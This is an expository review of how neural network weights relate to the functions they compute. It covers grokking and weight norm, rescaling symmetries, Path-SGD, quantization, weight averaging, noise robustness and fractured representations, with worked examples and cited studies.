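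The table of blocks limits what the method can detect. There are at most 65,536 different 4-by-4 blocks, and by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' formula, a random plane with ten million weights contains almost all of them. Beyond that size, the estimate depends mainly on how often each block occurs, and it misses larger patterns. The method also adds up the complexities of the bit-planes as if the planes were independent, which can overstate the total.

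The estimate can also change while the function stays the same. Reordering the hidden units changes which weights fall into the same block, and adding unused units with random weights adds random-looking blocks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cite function-preserving transformations as a reason to prefer description length to flatness, but the same objection applies to a description length computed from the weights.

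Whether the Pythia models become more compressible during training depends on how compressibility is measured. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that the weights of the one-billion-parameter model became more regular during training, even after the loss had levelled off. Urdshals and colleagues found that the Pythia models needed more quantization levels as training continued. Both can be true because weights can contain more repeated patterns while the loss becomes more sensitive to rounding. The first result suggests that the network is getting simpler and the second that it is getting more complex, but neither determines the description length of the function.

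## Weight norm during grokking

Nobody knows exactly which function a language model should learn, so it is hard to tell which measure describes the model correctly. The correct function is known for small arithmetic tasks, and on some of them networks show grokking, where they fit the training data early but generalize much later. In between, a network's answers on the training examples stay right while its answers on other inputs go from mostly wrong to almost all right. Researchers can therefore track the weights and the function through a single run and compare when each changes.

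### Fitting early and generalizing late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations, such as arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn about the numbers only from the equations. In one run on modular division, which used half of all equations for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other equations hardly changed before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The loss on those equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

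Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. This suggested that the size of the weights mattered. But Power and colleagues thought a preference for small weights could be only part of the explanation, because the division run used no weight decay and decay towards the initial weights worked almost as well as decay towards zero.

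### The weight-norm account

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks at different fixed weight norms and compared their losses. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain point. The test loss was lowest near a norm w_c and higher on both sides. A network that starts far above w_c quickly fits the training data, after which the gradient is almost zero and only weight decay keeps moving the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, the norm shrinks by a fraction ηγ per step, so a network that starts at norm w₀ reaches w_c after about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps. Halving the norm takes about 690 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and ten times as long at a weight decay of 0.1.

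Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate another network of the same design. Networks whose initial weights were twice the standard size did not generalize without weight decay. They generalized slowly with a decay of 0.03 and faster with a decay of 1. Networks that started with weights half the standard size generalized quickly in all three cases. Larger initial weights also produced grokking on other data. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the standard size, fitted the training set within 100 steps but did not begin to generalize until about step 1,000. On a task about molecules, tripling the initial weights delayed generalization to about step 10,000. This run had no weight decay, so Liu and colleagues had to assume some implicit pressure towards smaller weights.

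In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. With the norm held at 0.8 times its standard initial value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay should favour generalization over memorization. They suppose the network contains two circuits, mechanisms that turn inputs into class scores. One memorizes the training examples and the other applies a general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, scores grow with the cube of the norm, so a circuit that needs 20% less norm for the same scores produces scores almost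 twice as large at equal norm. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first. It can then lower the total of loss and weight penalty by shifting norm from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

A memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for each new example, but a general circuit does not. Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113. They obtained purely memorizing networks by training on random labels. They obtained purely general ones by training on large datasets and confirming that a known trigonometric algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed more norm to produce a given score, while the general ones did not. Results varied widely between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

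The account implies a critical dataset size, below which memorizing requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would return to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough subset of the data. It did. Also as predicted, the dataset size at which test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero was the same for every strength of weight decay. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial test accuracy, one of them at 83%. Because these predictions were made in advance, their success is strong evidence that the relative weight norms required for memorizing and generalizing matter when weight decay is present.

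Like the weight norm, efficiency changes under layer rescaling. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, since grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, such as the tendency Lyu and Li found for it to increase the normalized margin.

### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weight norm increased. They propose that such a network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the data as well as its initial kernel allows, and generalizes only later, when it learns features.

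They analyse a simpler model, f(x) = (α/N) Σ (h_i + ½εh_i²), where h_i = w_i·x and N is the number of hidden units. The correct output is ½(β·x)², and x has D components. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones like the target. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the network learns linear functions 500 times faster, so it begins by fitting a linear function to the data, and the test loss rises. The number of examples the network needs is proportional to D² with the initial kernel, but to D if it learns features. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these two amounts.

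Raising the output scale α made training lazier and lengthened the delay before generalization, while a small α removed the delay. A small α also removed grokking on MNIST and in a transformer trained on modular addition, without any change to the initial weight norm. These results suggest another reading of the *Omnigrok* experiments, that large initial weights delay generalization because they make training lazy. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights has about the same effect as quadrupling α.

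The model also shows that we can infer little about the final function from whether the weight norm rises or falls. The average squared weight length per hidden unit starts at D, and it is ‖β‖²/(αε) in a network that computes the target exactly. If ‖β‖² = D, the average doubles when αε is 0.5 and halves when αε is 2, although the final function is the same. Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output in their experiments, in which case the average always rises.

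Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay and with a rising norm. They also report that Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking by penalizing properties such as rank, and that the norm often grew while the network generalized. Minegishi and colleagues, they add, found that a sparse part of a network generalizes faster than a full network with the same norm.

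### Rounding errors and large scores

Under cross-entropy, the scores keep growing after the network has fitted its data, but computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score minus the other's. In the common 32-bit format, 1 + e^(−s) rounds to 1 once s exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and learning can stall. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), by Prieto and colleagues, calls this softmax collapse and argues that it can stop learning before the network generalizes.

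The 64-bit format raises the limit to about 36.7, which postpones the collapse. Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the probability formula with a function that grows more slowly. Preventing collapse led to generalization on all the common grokking tasks, and the networks with the slower-growing function needed no regularization. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores within a range the computer can handle.

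### Changing the norm and the scores separately

Observing ordinary runs cannot establish what effect the norm has, because weight decay changes the norm and the function together. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. The norm at memorization did not predict when the network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06), but runs in which the norm fell faster generalized sooner.

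When Truong and colleagues trained networks freely on addition modulo 59, the networks generalized at weight norms between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they had 30% or 65% of the equations. They also generalized when the norm was held anywhere from 15% below the usual value to 15% above it, so the usual value does not seem to be a threshold. To hold the norm fixed, the researchers multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the held norm roughly doubled the time the networks took to generalize.

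Multiplying the weights enlarges the scores, so this experiment also changes the function. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the norm from the size of the scores by dividing the scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it doesn't count towards the norm. The table shows the results for addition modulo 59 with cross-entropy. The size of the scores is the average length of the score vector after division, measured when the network generalizes.

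| Norm relative to baseline | Temperature | Size of scores | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

All these networks fitted the training data within 200 steps, so the temperature affected only the delay. Interpolating to the baseline score size gives about 5,170 steps, so restoring the scores to that size removed 83% of the delay that the larger norm had added. For addition modulo 97, it removed 89%. The size of the scores depends only on the network's outputs, so most of the weights' apparent effect on the delay came from the function the network computes.

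Other results in the same paper show that score size is not the whole cause either. Truong moved weight from the embedding layer to the output layer while keeping the total norm fixed. Score size stayed between 24 and 25, but the time to generalize fell from 3,962 steps to 1,825. At the extreme setting, 3 of the 12 runs did not generalize in time. With squared error, where the correct outputs fix the score size, a 15% larger norm still made generalization take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. Truong does not identify the cause in that case.

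Rounding errors also had the opposite effect from the one Prieto and colleagues describe. At 1.25 times the baseline norm, a 32-bit run with collapse on 31% of the training examples generalized after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit version had not generalized after 60,000. All these experiments used very small networks on modular addition, so the effect sizes may differ on other tasks.

### Linear mappings and compressed size

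In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) compare the weight norm with a measure they call the linear mapping number. For each pair of inputs, they move in a straight line between the two inputs' activations in the first hidden layer and measure how close the outputs come to a straight line, using the squared correlation r², which is 1 for a perfect line. They collect the r² values in a matrix and divide the absolute values of its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p_i. The linear mapping number is 2^(−Σ p_i log₂ p_i). If the inputs form c groups of equal size, and r² is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the linear mapping number is c.

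Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on bitwise exclusive or with five-digit binary numbers. In the addition run, the network had memorized by step 200 and generalized by step 7,600. Between those steps, the linear mapping number fell steadily and had a nearly linear relation to the test loss, while the norm's relation to the test loss was more complicated. In the bitwise task, the linear mapping number rose again after generalization and then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20, but the norm showed no such change. They suggest that the network handled each of the five digits with either three or four cases, since 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20, but they did not examine the network's mechanism to confirm this.

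The linear mapping number is computed from activations and outputs. Rescaling the units of a ReLU layer leaves it unchanged, because linear relationships between activations and outputs stay linear. It can still differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, two networks can both compute |x| for inputs between −10 and 10. The first applies its nonlinearity in the first hidden layer, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and all its later layers are linear. The second computes h = ReLU(x + 10), which is linear over this range, and applies its nonlinearity in the second hidden layer, as ReLU(h − 10) + ReLU(10 − h). For the inputs −1 and 2, the linear mapping number is 1 for the first network and about 1.7 for the second. The choice of layer also matters in practice, since the number levelled off soon after memorization when measured from the embedding or from the second hidden layer.

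DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimate complexity by compressing the weights. They first simplify the weights as far as they can without changing the training loss by more than a tolerance, usually 1, to remove random detail left over from initialization and training. They then measure the compressed size. It rose as networks memorized, peaked around the point of memorization, and fell as they generalized. The pattern was the same at other tolerances. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high.

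Compressed size measures the weights, although the network's outputs on the training data determine how much detail the compression ignores. DeMoss and colleagues prefer it to the norm because small weights can still store a lot of information in fine detail. Halving a weight's range saves only one bit. The fall in compressed size results partly from their regularization, which adds noise to the weights and penalizes the number of directions in which each weight matrix acts. Their unregularized networks never generalized, so comparing them with the regularized ones does not show whether compressed size would also fall in a network that generalizes while its norm rises.

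Their penalty uses the spectral entropy of each weight matrix, −Σ σ_i log σ_i, where the σ_i are the matrix's singular values divided by their sum. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the same name for a quantity computed from the network's internal representations, so a result about one measure need not hold for the other.

| Measure | Computed from | Course during grokking |
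|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | weights | with weight decay, usually peaks during overfitting and then falls; can rise throughout without it |
| Compressed size | weights, with a tolerance set by the training loss | peaks around memorization and falls during generalization |
| Linear mapping number | first hidden layer's activations and the outputs | falls between memorization and generalization |
| Test loss | outputs | can rise long after memorization before it falls |

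Measures of the weights can also change after the function has settled. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds that the rank of the embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each input symbol, falls about 20,000 steps after the jump in test accuracy. Measuring the rank at the jump would miss most of the simplification.

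## Networks with the same outputs that behave differently afterwards

Every function-space measure gives the same value to two networks with the same outputs. That is appropriate if people only run the networks. But people also train finished networks further, round their weights to save memory, and average several networks into one. These operations act on the weights, so two networks with identical outputs beforehand can have different outputs afterwards.

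Some experiments compare networks that give the same output on every input. Others compare networks with similar accuracy, which may already make different mistakes.

### One gradient step from equivalent weights

Consider the two-weight network θ2·ReLU(θ1x) with positive weights and a training example with input 1 and correct output y. Let e = θ1θ2 − y be its error. With squared-error loss ½e², the gradients are eθ2 and eθ1, and rescaling the weights to (αθ1, θ2/α) turns them into eθ2/α and αeθ1. After one step of size η, the output for input 1 is

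θ1θ2 − ηe(α²θ1² + θ2²/α²) + η²e²θ1θ2,

provided that the weights stay positive. The output now depends on α, although it did not before the step. For the two networks to remain equivalent, the step in the first weight would have to be α times as large as without rescaling. It is only 1/α times as large.

Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) and the new correct output for input 1 is 2. The loss starts at 0.5 for both versions of the network.

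| Step size | Output and loss from (1, 1) | Output and loss from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02, 0.480 | 2.0002, 0.00000002 |
| 0.1 | 1.21, 0.312 | 11.01, 40.6 |

With the smaller step, the unbalanced network almost reaches the target while the balanced one hardly moves. With the larger step, the unbalanced network overshoots so far that its loss rises eightyfold. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar disruption in a larger network when they rescaled a layer by a factor of 5.9 during training.

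Rescaling can also change which function the network learns, even if training continues until it fits the new example. Take a network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with one hidden unit for each input and all weights equal to 1. Its output for (1, 1) is 2. If we train it with very small steps until that output is 3, both slopes rise to 1.5. If we first rescale the x₁ unit's weights to (10, 0.1), which leaves the output unchanged for every input, the same training gives slopes of about 1.98 for x₁ and 1.02 for x₂. Both networks fit the new example, but for the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1.5 and the second about 1.98.

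### Path-SGD

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) introduced a training method that avoids this dependence on scale. For each weight, the method takes every input-to-output path through that weight, multiplies the squares of the other weights on the path, and adds up the products. It then divides the weight's gradient by this sum.

In the two-weight network, the divisor is θ2² for the first weight and θ1² for the second. With a step size of 0.1 and the new target of 2, the balanced network moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), and the unbalanced one moves from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). Both now output 1.21 for input 1 and are still rescaled versions of each other. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that rescaled versions of any ReLU network stay equivalent in this way after an update. Computing the divisors takes about as much computation as processing one more training example per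 batch.

The Path-SGD paper tested its method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. To create an unbalanced starting point, it drew 2,000 hidden units at random, with replacement, then multiplied each unit's incoming weights, and divided its outgoing weights, by ten times a random factor. This left the initial function unchanged but considerably harmed training with SGD and AdaGrad, whose errors were in many cases too high to fit on the published plots. Path-SGD produced identical curves from the balanced and unbalanced starting points.

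Path-SGD also often trained faster from ordinary balanced weights. It sometimes reached a considerably lower final test error than the other methods, although SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that Path-SGD also generalized better than SGD in recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. These gains suggest that removing the dependence on scale can help, but invariance alone does not guarantee them, because many update rules are invariant to rescaling and they can lead to different functions.

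### Choosing equivalent weights to speed up training

Path-SGD trains a network the same way whichever rescaled version of its weights it starts from. Teleportation instead moves the network, during training, to equivalent weights where the gradient is steeper. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues proposed the method in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) and reported faster training with gradient descent and AdaGrad on test functions, small regression problems and MNIST.

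The example above shows why this can work. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) does not change the loss but makes the squared gradient about fifty times larger. With a step size of 0.01, the next step removes almost all of the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the same move is harmful, so a method that looks for the steepest gradient must also limit how far it rescales.

A larger step size may provide part of the benefit without teleportation. With a step size of 0.41, the balanced network reaches an output of about 1.99 in one step. In a network with many units, however, rescaling can speed up some units relative to others, which a single larger step size cannot do. These changes in relative speed can also change what the network learns, as the two-input example shows.

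### Rounding the weights of MobileNetV2

Rounding weights to a few bits can have very different effects on networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes |x| with two hidden units whose incoming weights are 10 and −0.02 and whose outgoing weights are 0.1 and 50. Rounding the incoming weights to an 8-bit grid between −10 and 10 gives a spacing of about 0.08, so −0.02 becomes zero. The outgoing weights need a grid between −50 and 50, with a spacing of about 0.39, so 0.1 becomes zero. Each unit now has a zero weight, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the network instead uses weights of 1 and −1, rounding doesn't change its output.

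*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for small devices. It cites a report by Krishnamoorthi that rounding the network's weights to 8 bits reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 70.9% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

The cause was a large difference in weight ranges between channels, the groups of weights that each produce one output map of a layer. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) reports that this imbalance is present after engineers fold the normalization layers into the weights, a standard step that multiplies each channel by its own factor. Networks in practical use can therefore have strongly unbalanced weights, even if training itself avoids extreme rescalings.

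Nagel and colleagues rescale each channel before rounding. Let r₁ be the range of its incoming weights and r₂ the range of its outgoing weights. They divide the incoming weights by

s = √(r₁r₂)/r₂

and multiply the outgoing weights by s, which makes both ranges equal to √(r₁r₂). Applied to the weights (10, 0.1), this gives (1, 1), which also has the smallest weight norm and the lowest sharpness of all rescaled versions. In deeper networks, they repeat the procedure on pairs of neighbouring layers until the ranges settle.

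Another option is to give each channel its own grid, but some hardware does not support this. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* reports that this method reaches 70.65% accuracy at 8 bits, compared with 71.72% at full precision. Nagel and colleagues report that their method does better than this with a single grid for each layer, so it recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. It needs no training data or further training. Their version of the network stays close to full accuracy even at 6 bits, whereas the original already loses a significant amount at 12.

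Some of this improvement comes from steps that slightly change the full-precision function. Rescaling is exact for ReLU units, although if a network caps a unit's value, the cap has to be rescaled too. But Nagel and colleagues also shift large biases from one layer to the next, which is exact only when a unit's input stays above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that, if the inputs follow a bell curve, the shift is exact for 99.865% of them. Another step, which corrects the average error from rounding, also changes the function slightly. Rescaling alone accounts for the difference in the |x| example, so the basic point does not depend on these other steps.

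### Averaging the weights of two networks

Engineers sometimes merge networks by averaging their weights, which gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging can change the function even when both networks compute the same one. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a slope of 1, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives a slope of about 3.03.

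The order of the hidden units also matters when we merge two networks by averaging their weights. Suppose both networks compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) but store the two units in opposite orders. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero everywhere. If we swap the units of one network before averaging, the merged network computes |x| exactly.

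*Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, searches for the reordering of units that best aligns two separately trained networks. For wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the loss after this reordering stayed low along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. Networks that had appeared to be in separate low-loss regions were therefore in the same region once one of them was reordered.

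Aligning two networks' units before averaging the networks is often not enough, because separately trained networks rarely have identical units. If two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, their average has only 80% of that variance. Later layers then receive inputs that vary too little. Jordan and colleagues identified this problem in *REPAIR* (2022) and reduced it by rescaling the merged units' values.

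Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes removing the differences in scale by rescaling each unit's incoming weight vector to length 1, then matching units by how much the sets of inputs that activate them overlap. This matching depends on what each hidden unit computes, which can't be read directly from the raw weights or the network's final outputs.

### Input noise and weight noise

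The examples so far change the weights deliberately. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) ask what random noise implies about a network's internal representation, the values its hidden units take for each input. They study two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. If Q is an invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden values but not the output.

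Braun and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the inputs raises the expected loss in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product. That sum depends only on the function the network computes, so requiring robustness to input noise leaves the hidden representation almost completely free. For a network that had learned the positions of several items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the hidden values trace the outline of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. Requiring low error on new data does not constrain the representation either, because it also restricts only the product W₂W₁.

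Noise in the weights has a different effect. If X contains the training inputs and the noise in each layer has a suitable variance, the expected loss rises in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

up to a constant. Only some of the equivalent weights minimize this sum. All of these have the same dot products between the hidden vectors of any two training inputs, and the task determines what those products are. The hidden layer can still rotate as a whole, but it can no longer form an arbitrary shape.

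The same distinction appears in small ReLU networks. Each network in the table computes ReLU(x). Adding small random changes of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss at input 1 by about σ²/2 times the Hessian trace, on average. The last column uses σ = 0.1.

| Network | Hessian trace | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One unit with weights (1, 1) | 2 | 0.010 |
| Two copies of the unit, with outgoing weights halved | 2.5 | 0.0125 |
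| The original plus a unit with weights (1, 0) | 3 | 0.015 |
| One unit with weights (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 |

Here the sharpness of the actual weights is the right measure, because it predicts the damage from noise. A rescaling-invariant version would give the first and last networks the same value, despite the fiftyfold difference between them.

Braun and colleagues tested similar transformations on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from eight random starting points. As weight noise increased, rescaled networks and networks with duplicated or unused units lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. None of these networks was more sensitive to input noise than the original.

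A further transformation changed weights that act on input directions absent from the data, such as pixels that are always blank. It made the networks sensitive to input noise but had no effect on their response to weight noise. This transformation preserves the outputs only on inputs like those in the data, so the input noise may be exposing a difference in the functions the networks compute.

The representation also matters to anyone reading a network's hidden units. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on one set of hidden values and then moved the weights at random among equivalent solutions. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the decoder soon stopped working.

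### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often produces networks with good outputs but badly organized internal representations. They compare networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. One can therefore display the network's whole function, and the function each hidden unit computes, as images.

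One of the networks studied by Kumar and colleagues draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from small sets of variations. The researchers converted this network into a standard layered network, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights to reproduce its image. They describe the two images as effectively identical.

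Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network but only at the output of the trained one. Some units in the evolved network also corresponded to recognizable parts such as the eyes or mouth. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some changes to the evolved network made the skull wink or open its mouth, while changes to the trained network distorted the image without any recognizable pattern. They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single rule, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

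Kumar and colleagues acknowledge choosing example weights that showed each network at its best, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. They say the choices were broadly representative, and they published the full set. Because the trained network might contain orderly features spread across many units, they also examined combinations of units and moved the weights in random directions. The difference between the networks remained.

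Rescaling a ReLU network would not explain this kind of difference. If we multiply a weight by α and compensate elsewhere, varying that weight produces the same sequence of functions at a different speed, so a coherent sequence of images stays coherent. However, any score based on weight changes of a fixed size depends on the scale.

The comparison still favours the evolved network, because people had selected its ancestors partly for the variations they produced and because the network already represented the target image compactly. The experiment proves that two very different representations can produce almost the same image. It provides much less evidence about how often ordinary training misses a better representation, especially in large models.

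### Does gradient descent always produce fractured representations?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that architecture makes a large difference. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights, some symmetric features appeared. They also repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, reducing one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The result was best at a particular depth for each image.

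The score is the share of an image-generating network's nonzero weights that one can change slightly while an image-recognition model still recognizes the object in the image. It is an imperfect test of organization because a weight with no visible effect counts toward the score just as one that controls the mouth does.

In a simpler setting, one can prove that SGD chooses an orderly representation. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study two-layer networks that learn a linear function from normally distributed inputs. For example, a network can compute 2x₁ with two units as 2ReLU(x₁) − 2ReLU(−x₁). It can also use four units that point in other directions:

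ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both expressions equal 2x₁ for every input, and SGD would stay at either solution if it started there. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, from sufficiently small initial weights, SGD turns every unit towards the direction of the target or its opposite. The two-unit network in the example has its units aligned this way. It also has the smaller total strength (the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the units), at 4 compared with about 5.7 for the other network.

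This disproves any claim that SGD must produce a disorganized representation, but it provides little evidence about images, where the target is not linear. The result also allows many units to share the same direction, in proportions that depend on their initial weights, which makes the network orderly but redundant. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that SGD always produces disorganized representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to correct the problem within ordinary training by adding a loss term that rewards the kind of regularity found in the Picbreeder networks.

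### Fine-tuning on part of the image

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference in representation affects later learning. Both also co-authored the skull study, so this is not an independent replication. They trained each network on only part of the image, gradually shifting that part towards a changed version and then back to the original. After 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the image.

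The evolved networks forgot less than networks trained from scratch when learning four changes that suited the evolved networks, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a lot. The advantage therefore depends on what the network has to learn next.

The targets came from varying one weight of the evolved network, which might have made the task trivial for that network. Lehman and Stanley report that this weight was not among those that changed most during fine-tuning. They also found less forgetting with two targets from an image-editing model, although some other such targets worked less well.

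In another experiment, they added units to the evolved networks with outgoing weights close to zero, so the image stayed the same. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot. This comparison keeps the original features fixed and is closer to the exact transformations described above. But the added units also give training more weights to change, so the extra forgetting could come from the network's larger capacity or from how its representation is organized.

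They ran a similar test on |x|, training only on inputs from zero upwards and measuring how much the networks forgot below zero. A hand-built network that represented the symmetry forgot less than trained networks, as long as its target changed in small steps. But a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) without biases would forget nothing, because the second unit is inactive on the training inputs and its weights never change. This network handles the two sides separately, which is what Kumar and colleagues mean by fractured. The test may detect entanglement better than fracture.

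### Equal accuracy after different training histories

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) compares pairs of convolutional networks that started from identical weights. In each pair, one network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu compared their hidden layers with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 for perfect agreement. When the accuracies matched, the average score was 0.139 below 1. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was still 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the common data.

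These networks gave different labels to about 3% of the test images, so they do not compute the same function, and part of the difference between their hidden layers may reflect this. Rescaling individual hidden units by different factors can also change the similarity score, even if the outputs stay the same. Determining how much of the difference is due to task order would require comparing it with the difference between networks that had the same task history but saw their examples in a different order.

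The effect on later learning was small. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new output layers on their hidden values. One training order had an advantage of 0.58 percentage points with 50 labelled examples per digit, but only 0.09 points with 500. The networks had arranged the information differently, but a new output layer could recover almost all of it from either one.

### How closely the networks have to match

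*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. Whether that description applies depends on how closely the observed outputs agree and which inputs were checked.

| Comparison | What the networks share beforehand |
|---|---|
| Path-SGD's balanced and unbalanced starting points | outputs on every input |
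| Rescaled, duplicated and unused units in Braun and colleagues' experiments | outputs on every input |
| Changed weights from pixels that are always blank | outputs on inputs like those in the data |
| Evolved and trained skull networks | almost the same colour at every pixel |
| Separately trained networks before merging | similar accuracy |
| Mutlu's networks with different histories | similar accuracy, with about 3% of labels different |

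Proving that weights matter beyond the function requires networks whose outputs agree on every relevant input. The gradient-step calculation, the Path-SGD experiment and the rescaling step in quantization all use such networks. The skull comparison comes close on the pixels shown, but its networks may differ between or beyond them. Networks with equal accuracy are enough to support the more practical claim that one cannot tell from a test score how a network will respond to further training or merging. Differences in how these networks respond may come from their functions as well as their weights.
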